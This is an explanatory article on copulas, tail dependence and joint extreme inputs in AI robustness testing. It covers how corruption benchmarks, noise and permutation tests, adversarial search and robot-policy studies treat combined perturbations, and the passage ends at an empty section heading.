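# Tail dependence and joint extreme inputs in robustness testing of AI systems

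## What a robustness test does, and what it means for inputs to be extreme together

Robustness testing checks whether an AI system still performs when its inputs get worse than usual. A tester takes inputs that the system handles well, changes them in a controlled way, such as adding fog to a photograph or noise to a recording, and measures how far performance drops. Each kind of change is a perturbation, and its strength on a stated scale is its severity. The simplest tests apply one perturbation at a time, but in real conditions two or three inputs can reach unusual values at the same moment. A system that copes with each of them alone may not cope with all of them at once. Statisticians who study floods, storms and market crashes already have terms for large values that occur together, and their definitions also apply to AI testing.

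### A camera in glare, rain and dirt

Driving software that relies on cameras is a convenient example because its bad inputs are familiar. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), escalated its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-only driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In a follow-up letter that July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, in fog, in smoke, and in glare or direct sunlight. The letter lists these four conditions separately and has no entry for glare in fog.

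*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) uses a common test design. The researchers tested five models that answer questions about images in words. They made four damaged copies of each clean image, one each for glare, fog, motion blur and a partly blocked lens. They drew the severity of each copy at random from a fixed range, such as an opacity between 0.4 and 0.8 for fog, or two to four blurred ellipses for the blocked lens. Then they asked the models about the driving scene and measured each model's accuracy and how well its confidence matched that accuracy.

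On one set of questions, mostly about objects and where they are, the model Qwen3.5-9B answered 42.1% correctly on clean images, 40.9% with the lens partly blocked and 29.5% in glare. On questions from French driving-theory tests, the same model did slightly better in glare than without it (56.4% against 55.8%), so the effect of glare depends heavily on the task. Adding the two losses on the first set suggests that glare and a partly blocked lens together would lower accuracy by 13.8 percentage points, but that is only a guess, and a test with one perturbation per image cannot check it. The dataset *DRIVE-C* (2026) offers real driving footage with degradations at several severity levels, so testers can measure how performance falls as one condition worsens, but severity levels alone do not show what happens when conditions combine.

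In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology drove a simulated car at 30 miles per hour towards a stop sign. They varied cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and compass direction, each at three levels, and combined these with four degrees of obstruction in front of or behind the sign, for 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. The five object detectors passed a scenario only if their average confidence reached 0.75 while the car was still more than 25.55 metres away, its stopping distance on a dry road, and stayed at least that high as the car came closer. A single "rain" setting in the simulator controls the puddles, the falling rain and the droplets on the camera, so the road and the lens always get wetter together.

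### What counts as extreme

Suppose a fleet of cars records a million video frames over a year, and each frame has a glare reading and a rain reading. The marginal distribution of glare is the distribution of the glare readings, ignoring rain. F₁(x) is the share of frames with glare at or below x, and F₂(x) is the same share for rain.

The u-quantile of an input is the value that a share u of its readings do not go above. With u = 0.99, 99% of frames have glare at or below the quantile and 1% have more. A reading beyond a chosen threshold is an exceedance. A joint extreme is a frame in which two or more inputs lie beyond a high quantile of their own distributions. (Or a low one. Darkness is an extreme of light, and flipping the sign of the reading turns low extremes into high ones.)

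Whether an input is "extreme" in this sense depends on where the cars drive. The 99% quantile of rain in a desert city may be ordinary rain somewhere else, so severity alone doesn't determine the quantile. Mammen and colleagues used fog opacities up to 0.8, but we would have to measure real fog on a given road to know whether 0.8 is the 90% quantile there or the 99.99% quantile.

### Sklar's theorem and the copula

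Two marginal distributions leave open whether the glare and the rain turn up in the same frames. The missing piece is the copula. Sklar's theorem, as Das and Fasen-Hartmann (2024), in *Asymptotic Independence in Higher Dimensions and Its Implications on Risk Management*, state it, holds for any joint distribution F of d inputs with marginal distributions F₁, …, F_d. There is always a function C, the copula, such that

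F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d)).

The left side is the share of frames in which every input is at or below its given value. On the right, each F converts a value to its percentile, and C gives the share of frames in which every input is at or below its percentile. C is itself a joint distribution whose marginals are all uniform between 0 and 1. The F's contain all the information about units and typical sizes, while C describes how the inputs' ranks are related, such as whether the frames with the most glare also have the most rain, the least, or neither. Switching the rain gauge from millimetres to inches changes F₂ but not C. If the inputs are independent, C is the product of the percentiles.

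Conversely, any set of marginals combined with any copula gives a valid joint distribution. A tester can therefore match the distribution of each input exactly and still get the joint distribution wrong. For example, if a tester draws glare and rain independently, each from its true distribution, the test has the correct marginals but uses the independence copula, even if glare and rain are dependent in real weather.

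The copula is unique when the marginals are continuous, but a coarse severity scale makes them discrete. With fog at three levels, as in the stop-sign test, many copulas fit the same data. If a third of the scenarios are at the top level, the scale cannot separate the foggiest 1% of scenarios from the rest of that third.

### χ(u) and its limit

The copula covers the whole range of the inputs, and a test of extremes needs only one corner of it. The usual measure for that corner is χ(u), the probability that one input exceeds its u-quantile given that another exceeds its own. A standard reference is Coles, Heffernan and Tawn (1999), in *Dependence Measures for Extreme Value Analyses*. It comes straight out of the copula. The share of frames in which both inputs exceed their u-quantiles is 1 − 2u + C(u,u): start with everything, take away the frames where the first input is at or below its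 quantile and the frames where the second is, then add back the frames subtracted twice. Dividing by 1 − u, the share in which one given input exceeds, gives the formula in *Joint modelling of the body and tail of bivariate data* (2022):

χ(u) = (1 − 2u + C(u,u)) / (1 − u).

For example, glare and rain each exceed their 99% quantile in 1% of frames. If they are independent, both exceed it in 0.01% of frames (1% of 1%), and χ(0.99) is 0.01. If χ(0.99) is 0.25, a quarter of the extreme-glare frames also have extreme rain, so both are extreme in 0.25% of frames. If they always move together, like the puddles and lens droplets in the simulator, both are extreme in 1% of frames and χ(0.99) is 1. Joint extremes are 100 times as common in the last case as in the first, but the marginals are identical in all three, so the difference can't be detected from them.

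The tail dependence coefficient λ is the limit of χ(u) as u approaches 1, where the limit exists. Extreme value statisticians usually write χ for this limit and probabilists write λ, according to the OpenTURNS software documentation page *Tail dependence coefficients*. Writing λ distinguishes the limit from χ(u), which is the value at a particular threshold u.

If λ is above 0, the two inputs show asymptotic dependence, meaning that some steady fraction of one input's extremes coincides with the other's however high the threshold. If λ = 0, they show asymptotic independence, and joint extremes become negligible relative to single ones as the threshold rises. The name is misleading because asymptotic independence is much weaker than independence, and the inputs may still be clearly related at every threshold anyone will observe. For example, two inputs with a bivariate normal distribution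 have λ = 0 at any correlation below 1, even 0.95.

How much the difference matters depends on how extreme the tested inputs are. The table gives the expected number of joint extremes in a million frames. The third column uses an asymptotically independent structure that Das and Fasen-Hartmann take from reliability theory, in which the share of frames with joint extremes is (1 − u)^1.5.

| Threshold for each input | Independent | Related, but λ = 0 | χ(u) steady at 0.25 | Always together |
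|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% quantile | 10,000 | 31,600 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| 99% quantile | 100 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% quantile | 1 | 32 | 250 | 1,000 |

At the 90% quantile, the related pair with λ = 0 produces more joint extremes than the pair with λ = 0.25, but at the 99.9% quantile it produces about an eighth as many. Each time single exceedances become ten times rarer, joint exceedances become ten times rarer under asymptotic dependence, about 32 times rarer for the related pair with λ = 0, and a hundred times rarer under exact independence. *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) sets out the contrast between asymptotic dependence and exact independence in general form.

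The value of χ at one moderate threshold is therefore a poor guide to its value at the next. A tester who saw only the top row for that pair, where χ(0.9) is about 0.32, and assumed the fraction would hold would expect 316 joint extremes at the 99.9% quantile, but there are only 32. *Dissecting the multivariate extremal index and tail dependence* (2017) contains a warning about this overestimate.

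Both patterns occur in real data. In *Sparse Structures for Multivariate Extremes* (2020), the curve of χ(u) for two neighbouring measuring stations levels off above zero, while the curve for two distant stations falls towards zero. The returns on JP Morgan and Citibank shares look asymptotically dependent. Whether glare and rain are asymptotically dependent has to be determined from data, and the answer may differ for rain and lens dirt.

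With three inputs, such as glare, rain and a dirty lens, checking the pairs is not enough, because the pairwise values do not determine the value for all three. *Extreme value methods for estimating rare events in Utopia* (2023) extends the definition to more than two inputs by dividing the probability that all of them exceed their u-quantiles by 1 − u. Suppose each pair exceeds its 99% quantiles together in 0.01% of frames, as independent inputs would. If all three inputs are fully independent, they are extreme together in one frame per million. If the third is extreme whenever the other two are, they are extreme together in 100 frames per million, although each pair still looks independent. Das and Fasen-Hartmann distinguish the two situations in the limit. Pairwise asymptotic independence means that λ is 0 for every pair. Mutual asymptotic independence is stricter and requires that, for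 any group of inputs, the chance that all are extreme becomes negligible relative to the chance that all but one are.

### How often it happens and how the system copes

χ(u) and λ describe weather, dirt and sunlight. They would be the same if the car had no camera. Whether the perception model fails in a joint extreme, and fails more than the single extremes would lead anyone to expect, is a fact about the model. A failure rate mixes the two, and it is easy to take evidence about one for evidence about the other.

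An invented example shows how interaction and tail dependence combine. Suppose a model fails on 5% of frames with extreme glare alone and 5% of frames with extreme rain alone. If the two causes of failure act independently, it should fail on about 9.75% of frames with both (1 − 0.95²). If it actually fails on 60%, the gap between the two figures is the interaction. Suppose also that the model processes a million road frames, and that "extreme" means above the 99% quantile. If glare and rain are independent, 100 frames are joint extremes and the model fails on 60 of them, compared with 990 failures on frames with one extreme. If χ(0.99) is 0.25, it fails on 1,500 joint extremes and 750 single ones. Joint extremes account for 6% of these failures in the first case and two thirds in the second, although the model is the same.

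Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that flexible models such as neural networks make almost no assumptions about how their data arise. This helps them where data are dense but leaves their behaviour arbitrary where data are missing. A training set can contain many frames with glare and many with rain, but hardly any with both. This scarcity is a general reason to expect problems when both are extreme. It makes an interaction between glare and rain plausible, but does not show that any particular system has one.

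The stop-sign experiment shows how hard the two are to separate. Its grid gives every combination equal weight, so the worst fog, the worst rain and a night-time sun occur together in 36 of the 972 scenarios, or 3.7%. That share follows from the design and doesn't measure how often these conditions occur together on real roads.

The evidence for interaction is suggestive but somewhat weaker than it looks. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that performance drops when obstructions are combined with bad weather, and their four detailed cases from the grid partly support this. But in all four, an ambulance partly hides the sign, which is enough to make the detectors fail the test even in clear weather. They reach the required confidence only within 13.55 metres, far too late. Adding heavy rain and some cloud reduces that distance to 11 or 12 metres. Establishing an interaction would also require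 the result for the same rain with the sign in full view, which is one of the grid's scenarios. Similarly, the confidence of one detector, YOLOv8, varies most when thick fog is combined with darkness, but two separate effects added together would also produce a peak there.

Rain also increases the car's stopping distance, but the pass mark does not account for this. With a one-second reaction time, Vassilev and colleagues calculate a stopping distance of 25.84 metres on dry asphalt and 50.72 metres on wet. They use the dry value as the pass mark in every scenario, including the rainy ones. A detector that recognises the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain would therefore pass, even though the car would run past the sign.

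## Checking which joint extremes a standard test can reach

If a model fails on 60% of the frames that have both extreme glare and extreme rain, a test that never puts the two in one frame will miss the problem. Every test has a generator, the procedure that produces its perturbed inputs. For the common generators, a tester can work out with a little arithmetic, before running the test, which combinations will appear and how often. These methods were built to measure other things, and mostly they do that well, but it is a mistake to read a pass as covering combinations the generator never produced.

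### Fixed corruption suites

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that researchers still use in 2026. It consists of labelled ImageNet photographs damaged by 15 kinds of corruption, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Each kind has five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. Four extra kinds bring the totals to 19 kinds and 95 versions.

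Each version contains one corruption. Fog at severity 5 makes up one version in 95, motion blur at severity 5 makes up another, and fog with motion blur makes up none. Nineteen kinds form 171 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of severities, so the suite leaves out 4,275 settings with two corruptions, before anyone counts triples. The one overlap is an accident of storage: Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a noisy image also has slight compression damage. (Their introduction points out that people cope with snow, blur, pixelation and new combinations of these. The benchmark has no such combinations.)

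The weights are also artificial. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's expected accuracy when corruptions occur at roughly their real-world frequency, but their published score is a plain average. For each of 15 types of corruption, they add up the model's error rates at five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as a baseline. Then they average the 15 results. Severe fog therefore gets the same weight as mild fog, however rare it is on real roads.

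A fixed list of corruptions is sensible for comparing models because it stops researchers from choosing flattering corruptions afterwards. It also let Hendrycks and Dietterich show that networks from AlexNet to ResNet had become more accurate on damaged images, while the drop in accuracy from clean to damaged images had hardly changed.

Newer suites mostly add more kinds of corruption. The experiments in *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) use ImageNet-C and two successors that add 10 and 12 kinds, for a total of 37. If each image received only one corruption, all 666 pairs would remain untested. *BIRD* (2025) uses the four extra kinds in ImageNet-C to check whether robustness carries over to corruptions not used in training. This is useful, but it doesn't test whether robustness carries over to combinations.

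Benchmarks for text and code follow the same pattern. CheckList, a set of language tests, checks each capability largely in isolation, according to *TESTNAV* (2026), which searches over combined perturbations. ReCode, a benchmark for models that write code, measures performance separately for typing errors, changes of letter case, extra spaces and extra line breaks.

Stacking corruptions can make an image impossible to classify. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object, and two corruptions at severity 4 might hide it as well. A tester who adds combinations has to check that the correct answer is still recoverable, or some of the "failures" will not be evidence of a weakness in the model.

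### Independent noise on every feature

For data in tables, a common test adds random noise to every column. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, change feature i of a case from x_i to

x̃_i = x_i + σ · std(X_i) · ε_i, with ε_i ~ N(0, 1).

Here std(X_i) is the standard deviation of feature i, so each feature gets noise in proportion to its spread. The number σ sets the overall strength of the noise, and ε_i is drawn separately for each feature from a standard normal distribution.

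This generator changes every feature of every case, so it looks like a thorough test of combinations. But the draws are independent. With ten features, the number of draws beyond their own 99% quantiles follows a binomial distribution with ten trials and a success probability of 0.01. The probability of at least three is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10(0.01)(0.99⁹) − 45(0.01²)(0.99⁸) ≈ 0.000114,

or about 1.1 cases per 10,000. The table compares this with ten draws that always move together. In both columns each single draw is extreme in 1% of cases.

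| Draws beyond their 99% quantile, out of ten | Cases per 10,000, independent | Cases per 10,000, always together |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 956 | 100 |
| At least two | 43 | 100 |
| At least three | 1.1 | 100 |
| At least four | 0.02 | 100 |

Independent draws rarely put several extremes in the same case. Almost one case in ten has an extreme draw, and nearly all of those have only one. A wine-quality dataset that Mikriukov and colleagues use has 11 features and 975 test rows. One pass over those rows should produce, on average, 0.15 rows with three or more extreme draws, so a tester would need six or seven passes to expect one.

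Increasing σ produces more joint extremes. The table counts extreme noise, but the model receives the original value plus the noise. Suppose the ten features are normal and independent, and σ = 1. The noise doubles each feature's variance, so a perturbed feature exceeds the original 99% quantile in 5% of cases instead of 1%. At least three of the ten do so in about 115 cases per 10,000, a hundredfold increase. However, every feature is now extreme five times as often, so the marginal distributions are wrong as well, and a model that fails this test may be failing on single extremes.

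Strong noise also weakens any dependence in the data. Independent noise does not change the covariance of two features but multiplies each variance by 1 + σ², so a correlation of ρ falls to ρ/(1 + σ²). At σ = 1, a correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.4.

*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) uses nearly the same noise but adds a setting p, the probability that a given value receives any noise. The paper reports tests with p at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At p = 1, three or more of ten draws are extreme in 114 cases per million. At p = 0.25, this falls to 1.9 per million, because three particular features can all receive extreme noise only if each of them receives noise.

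Neither study needs joint extremes. Mikriukov and colleagues ask whether a model's uncertainty predicts when explanations of its output become unstable. Levene and Harris look for the level that a model's mean squared error over a whole dataset will stay below with 95% probability, and they plot how that level rises as σ goes from 0 to 1. The formula accurately describes small independent disturbances, such as unrelated measurement errors, but not a storm, which disturbs many sensors for the same reason.

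### Shuffling columns between rows

Mikriukov and colleagues also use a permutation test, in which they pick a fraction of the features and shuffle their values across rows. Each shuffled column contains exactly the same numbers as before, so its marginal distribution survives. Its relation to the correct answer does not, and neither does its relation to the other columns, provided that each column gets its own shuffle. (If the chosen columns move together as a block, they keep their dependence on one another.)

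In the earlier example with χ(0.99) = 0.25, shuffling the rain column would cut frames with both extreme glare and extreme rain by 96%, from 2,500 in a million to about 100.

If two inputs rarely peak together in reality, shuffling creates joint extremes that the real data lack, such as blinding sunlight during a snowstorm. Such rows can be worth testing, but a failure on one may not matter in practice, and the answer recorded for the original row may no longer be correct. Shuffling also cannot produce a reading larger than the largest in the data.

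Permutation is a good way to measure how much a model relies on a feature's connection with everything else. It also gives a baseline for dependence, since shuffling leaves roughly as many joint extremes as independence would produce.

### Adversarial search within a bound

An adversarial test looks for the most damaging change instead of drawing one at random. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the usual criterion as

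min P(f(x + δ) = y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖_p < b,

where f is the model, y is the correct answer and b is a small budget. With the maximum norm (p = ∞), no single coordinate may move further than the budget, but all of them may move that far at once.

One of the attacks that Mikriukov and colleagues run, the basic iterative method, takes ten steps and lets each feature move at most ε from its starting value. Each step moves every feature by 0.25ε in the direction that would increase the model's error, then pulls any feature that has passed the limit back to it. Four steps in the same direction are enough to reach the limit, so a search can easily end with every feature there, a pattern that independent noise would almost never produce.

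These are extremes of the change, though, and the resulting input may still be ordinary. On a normal feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the 99% quantile is 2.33 above the mean. With a budget of 0.1, the search can move a case past that quantile only if it is already more than 2.23 above the mean, as 1.3% of cases are. Even if the search raised all ten features by 0.1 every time, and the features were independent, three or more would end up beyond their quantiles in only about 2.5 cases per 10,000. The search is even less able to produce heavy fog on a photograph, because fog changes most pixels by far more than a budget chosen to keep the change invisible.

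A search can also show that a damaging input exists near a given case, but not how likely that input is to occur in the world. It is the right approach for security, because an attacker looks for damaging inputs deliberately. The results can carry over to ordinary damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against adversarial changes substantially improved stability under common perturbations, although attackers had already found a way around it.

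### Held-out data and the average error

The simplest test measures the model's error on held-out real data. If the data come from the conditions in which the system will operate, this is the only method so far with both the right marginals and the right copula. But the test set will contain very few joint extremes. With χ(0.99) = 0.25, we would expect only 25 frames with both extreme glare and extreme rain in a test set of 10,000.

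Suppose the model fails on 15 of those 25 frames. The estimated failure rate is 60%, but with so few frames the true rate could plausibly range from about 40% to 80%. Those 15 failures add 0.15 percentage points to the overall error, which most people would not notice.

Jalalzai, Clémençon and Sabourin (2018), in *On Binary Classification in Extreme Regions*, write the reason as an identity. Let X be the vector of inputs, Y the correct label, g a classifier and t a high threshold for the size of X. Then the overall error is

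L(g) = P(‖X‖ > t) · P(g(X) ≠ Y | ‖X‖ > t) + P(‖X‖ ≤ t) · P(g(X) ≠ Y | ‖X‖ ≤ t).

The total error L(g) is the average error in the extreme region times that region's probability, plus the average error on the rest of the inputs times the probability of the rest. Neither term can be negative, so the average error in the extreme region is at most L(g) divided by the region's probability.

The same holds for any region, including the joint extremes. If they make up 0.25% of frames and the overall error is 1%, the bound on their error is 1%/0.25%, or 400%, so the model could fail on all of these frames and still have an overall error of 1%. To guarantee an error of at most 10% on them, the overall error would have to be at most 0.025%.

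Training has the same problem. The usual method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the classifier with the lowest average error on the training data, and getting a rare region right barely changes that average. *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes* (2021) discusses an "always optimistic" classifier that never forecasts an extreme event. If the event happens 1% of the time, this useless classifier is right 99% of the time. Clémençon, Jalalzai and colleagues (2021), in *Concentration bounds for the empirical angular measure with statistical learning applications*, note that good overall performance does not guarantee good performance even where a single input exceeds a high quantile.

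### Learning from the extreme cases only

Jalalzai and colleagues propose to fix this by dropping the second term and minimising only the error in the extreme region. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Put all inputs on a common scale by replacing each value with 1/(1 − F), where F is its percentile in the data. A value at the 99% quantile becomes 100, and one at the 99.9% quantile becomes 1,000.
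2. Measure the size of each case, for example by adding up its rescaled inputs. Keep the k largest cases and discard the rest.
3. Divide each remaining case by its size, which leaves only its direction, and train the classifier on directions.

A frame with glare and rain both at their 99% quantiles becomes (100, 100), with the direction (0.5, 0.5). A frame with both at their 99.9% quantiles becomes (1000, 1000), which has the same direction. A frame with extreme glare and median rain becomes (100, 2), whose direction is close to (1, 0). The direction therefore shows which inputs are large together, but not how large they are.

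Under certain assumptions, a classifier can ignore size without losing accuracy in the limit. The main assumption, multivariate regular variation, requires the directions of the rescaled cases in each class to approach a stable distribution as the threshold rises. The probability of each label at a given direction must also converge. Jalalzai and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier far out in the tail then depends on direction alone. What a classifier learns from cases at the 99% quantile therefore still applies at the 99.9% quantile, where there may be no data.

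This approach needs a large sample because the gap between the trained classifier and the best one shrinks like 1/√k, where k is the number of extreme cases, not of all cases. Halving the gap takes four times as many extreme cases. As Engelke and colleagues explain, cross-validation in a rare region has the same limitation, because its error bounds depend on the number of cases inside the region.

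Jalalzai and colleagues compared ordinary random forests with forests trained on directions, in simulations with 5,000 training points per class and k = 100. They tested both on increasingly extreme points, down to the top 30% of the extreme test set. The ordinary forests' error rose as the points became more extreme, and the forests trained on directions did better. The pattern was similar on real data about where proteins sit in a bacterial cell, but that dataset has only 336 cases. A third of them went into the test set, so the 100 "extreme" training cases were almost half of the training data and provide little evidence about the 99% quantile.

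A case can count as extreme when only one input is extreme. If "extreme" means that glare or rain exceeds its 99% quantile, and χ(0.99) is 0.25, then 1.75% of frames qualify and only a seventh of those are joint extremes. If the inputs are independent, joint extremes make up about 0.5% of the qualifying frames. An average over the extreme region can therefore hide failures on joint extremes, just as the overall average hides failures on extremes in general.

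The theory is weakest under asymptotic independence. Far enough out, nearly all extremes then involve only one input, so joint extremes have no weight in the limiting error that the classifier minimises. Clémençon and colleagues extend the guarantee to the realistic case where the marginal distributions are unknown and must be estimated from ranks, but the same difficulty remains. They exclude extremes in which some input is negligible next to the others, and their bound includes a penalty that grows with the share excluded. When most extremes involve only one input, this penalty is large and the guarantee is of little use.

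A tester can still use the central idea without the theorems by reporting the error on joint extremes separately, along with the number of cases it is based on. Code for the training methods is also available. Clémençon and Sabourin (2025) review this line of work in *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* and point to MLExtreme, a Python package that implements much of it. Engelke and colleagues mention an application to language, but it required a purpose-built way of turning words into heavy-tailed vectors and is very different from testing a camera system in a storm.

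### What the toolkits offer

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 open-source robustness tools, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Foolbox and CleverHans. Most of them focus on deep learning models and evasion attacks, which alter an input to fool a trained model. A tester who uses one of these tools will therefore probably start with an adversarial search.

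On 21 January 2026, only five of the 28 had received a code change in the previous 180 days. CleverHans, with more than 6,400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, was not among them. Inactive software may still run well, but a tester who needs a new feature will probably have to write it.

Other tools concentrate on natural damage. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* (2026), RichardWebster and Veenhuis of the software company Kitware demonstrate NRTK, a toolkit that simulates real-world conditions on images and varies their settings in controlled sweeps. They present it as a complement to field data, which they call the gold standard. A sweep can reach joint extremes if it varies two perturbations at once. But as with the stop-sign grid, the share of runs that are joint extremes depends on the levels the tester chooses, not on how often the weather produces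 them.

DeepBench, the toolkit in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), selects perturbations to suit the domain. The user describes the domain in words, and a language model (GPT-4o by default) picks suitable corruptions from a fixed list. A configuration file records the corruptions to apply and their parameters, and DeepBench processes every image under each condition in the file. This should make the individual perturbations more realistic, but it does not establish how often they occur together.

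Neither Kitware's outline nor the description of DeepBench's configuration file includes a setting for the dependence between perturbations. This is weak evidence about toolkits in general, since short descriptions leave out many options. The lack of a setting may also matter little in practice, because DeepBench accepts new corruptions through a Python interface. A user could write "glare with rain" as one corruption that draws both severities from a chosen copula, although knowing which copula to choose is the hard part.

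## Testing whether combined perturbations cause failures that single ones miss

Once a generator can put glare and rain into the same frame, a tester can check whether the pair causes more failures than the two do separately. A low pass rate under the pair doesn't prove that they interact, because glare may cause failures in some frames and rain in others, and the pair would then cause failures in both groups. The most detailed evidence comes from simulated robot arms, because a researcher can replay the same scene under every condition.

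### Pairing single and combined runs

*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) introduced LIBERO-CTRL, a test for vision-language-action policies, which are models that take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. The test uses the 40 tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, from LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark.

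The six perturbation axes are the camera's position, the lighting, the arm's starting pose, image quality, how accurately the arm carries out commands, and the wording of the instruction. For the first five, Sawada and Kasahara divide each parameter change by a fixed scale, u_i = Δp_i/σ_i, and define severity as the length of the resulting vector, r = ‖u‖₂. The three severity levels are r = 2, 4 and 8. At r = 8, a lighting perturbation that changes only brightness multiplies or divides the scene's brightness by four, and a camera perturbation that changes only the horizontal angle turns the view by 27.9°. Wording has no such scale, so its three levels are increasingly thorough paraphrases.

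A case consists of a task, a starting state and one preset for each axis. Ten starting states for each of 40 tasks give 400 cases per severity. The policy attempts each case seven times, once under each of the six perturbations alone and once under all six together, with the same settings. Three severities therefore take 8,400 runs per policy. Sawada and Kasahara tested six publicly released policies with 0.68 million to 7.54 billion parameters.

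They compare three success rates:

- S_indep is the product of the six single-axis success rates. It predicts how many cases would pass all six single tests if passing one said nothing about passing another.
- S_conj is the share of cases that actually pass all six single tests.
- S_sim is the share that pass with all six perturbations at once.

The runs are paired so that S_conj can be measured. Suppose two perturbations each cause 25% of cases to fail. If they break the same cases, 75% pass both tests, but if there is no overlap, only 50% do. Multiplying the two pass rates gives 56.25% either way.

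Adding and subtracting S_conj splits the gap between prediction and result into two parts:

S_sim − S_indep = (S_conj − S_indep) + (S_sim − S_conj) = D + I.

D measures how much the single-axis failures overlap, and a tester can calculate it without running the combined condition. I is the change in success when the perturbations act together.

Sawada and Kasahara illustrate this with six invented cases. Three of the perturbations each break one case, a different one each time, and the other three break none. The product of the individual pass rates is therefore (5/6)³ = 0.579. Three of the six cases pass every perturbation applied separately, so S_conj is 0.500. Two pass when the perturbations are combined, so S_sim is 0.333. Subtracting the product from S_conj gives D = −0.079, and subtracting S_conj from S_sim gives I = −0.167.

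I has its own weakness. It is a difference between two averages, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. An emergent failure is a case that passes under each perturbation alone but fails when they are combined. A compensated success is a case that fails under at least one perturbation alone but passes when they are combined. If R_e and R_c are the shares of cases of each kind, then S_sim = S_conj − R_e + R_c, and so I = R_c − R_e. In the six-case example, the drop from three passes to two could come from one emergent failure, from two emergent failures and one compensated success, or from three emergent failures and two compensated successes. The three success rates would be the same whether one, three or five cases changed outcome.

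### How many cases change outcome

This cancellation happens in the real results. At the middle severity, the policy OpenVLA-OFT had 54 emergent failures and 55 compensated successes in 400 cases. More than a quarter of its cases changed outcome, but the combined success rate was within 0.25 percentage points of S_conj.

The table gives the results for five of the 18 pairings of policy and severity. Some of the individual rates for UniVLA and VLA-JEPA are calculated from other published rates. The intervals come from resampling whole tasks, since ten cases of one task are likely to succeed or fail together.

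| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Cases that change outcome | I, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75% | 8.75% | 18.50% | −1.00 (includes zero) |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.50% | 12.50% | 29.00% | −4.00 (−10.00 to +2.25) |
| OpenVLA-OFT, middle | 13.50% | 13.75% | 27.25% | +0.25 (−6.00 to +6.51) |
| π0.5, middle | 20.25% | 13.25% | 33.50% | −7.00 (−13.50 to −0.50) |
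| VLA-JEPA, middle | 22.75% | 11.75% | 34.50% | −11.00 (−19.50 to −2.75) |

The interval for I excludes zero in 10 of the 18 pairings. VLA-JEPA has the largest share of changed outcomes in the study, at 34.50%.

At mild severity, VLA-JEPA failed 52 of 400 cases under the combination, and 39 of those 52 (75%) had passed all six single tests. This matters to testers because single-axis testing would have given no warning about those 39 cases. However, the 75% figure is weaker evidence of interaction than it looks, because about 88% of all VLA-JEPA's cases passed all six single tests. If the combined failures were spread randomly across cases, about 88% of them would also have passed every single test, which is more than the actual 75%.

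Chance could explain these changes in outcome, because VLA-JEPA, π0.5 and SmolVLA choose their actions partly at random and can fail a case on one attempt and pass it on the next. If single and combined outcomes were completely unrelated, we would expect 21.9% of VLA-JEPA's mild cases to change outcome, which is not far above the observed 18.5%. Of the 48 cases that failed at least one single test, 35 passed with all six perturbations, and adding five more perturbations is unlikely to have helped in most of those cases.

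Sawada and Kasahara repeated all 8,400 runs for these three policies with a different random seed to check whether the results depended on it. The rates of emergent failure changed by at most 2.25 points and the rates of compensated success by at most 2.75. The signed difference, I, was less stable. For π0.5 at the middle severity, it shrank from −7.00 to −3.00 and was no longer significantly different from zero. SmolVLA's difference at the same severity, originally +5.50 (interval +1.75 to +9.50), also lost significance. The larger imbalances persisted, including VLA-JEPA's at the two higher severities.

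However, stable rates do not rule out chance. A coin lands heads about half the time in every batch of 400 tosses, even though each toss is random. A better check would be to compare the two combined runs of each case, which the repeat evaluation already contains, and count how many cases change outcome when only the seed differs.

Random failures also push I upward, because a case has to pass all six single-perturbation runs to count towards S_conj but only the one combined run to count towards S_sim. A policy that randomly failed 5% of all runs would pass all six single tests 73.5% of the time and the combined test 95% of the time. This could explain a positive I like SmolVLA's, especially as SmolVLA fails almost a quarter of unperturbed runs. Random failures cannot explain VLA-JEPA's I of −11 points, so that result is one of the better pieces of evidence for a harmful interaction.

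OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA do not choose actions at random, so their changed outcomes must have another cause. Some may be borderline cases, in which any small change to the image turns a successful grasp into a failure or the reverse. The combination would still have caused these changes, but they would not help an engineer decide which perturbations to worry about.

The design has two limits that particularly affect the high severities. UniVLA succeeds in only 3.8% of cases under the most severe camera perturbation alone, so at most 3.8% of its cases can be emergent failures at that severity. PredVLA, the smallest policy, passes 1.2% of combined cases at mild severity and almost none above that, largely because paraphrased instructions already make it fail. A low rate of changed outcomes for such a policy provides little evidence about interaction.

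### Combinations that collapse

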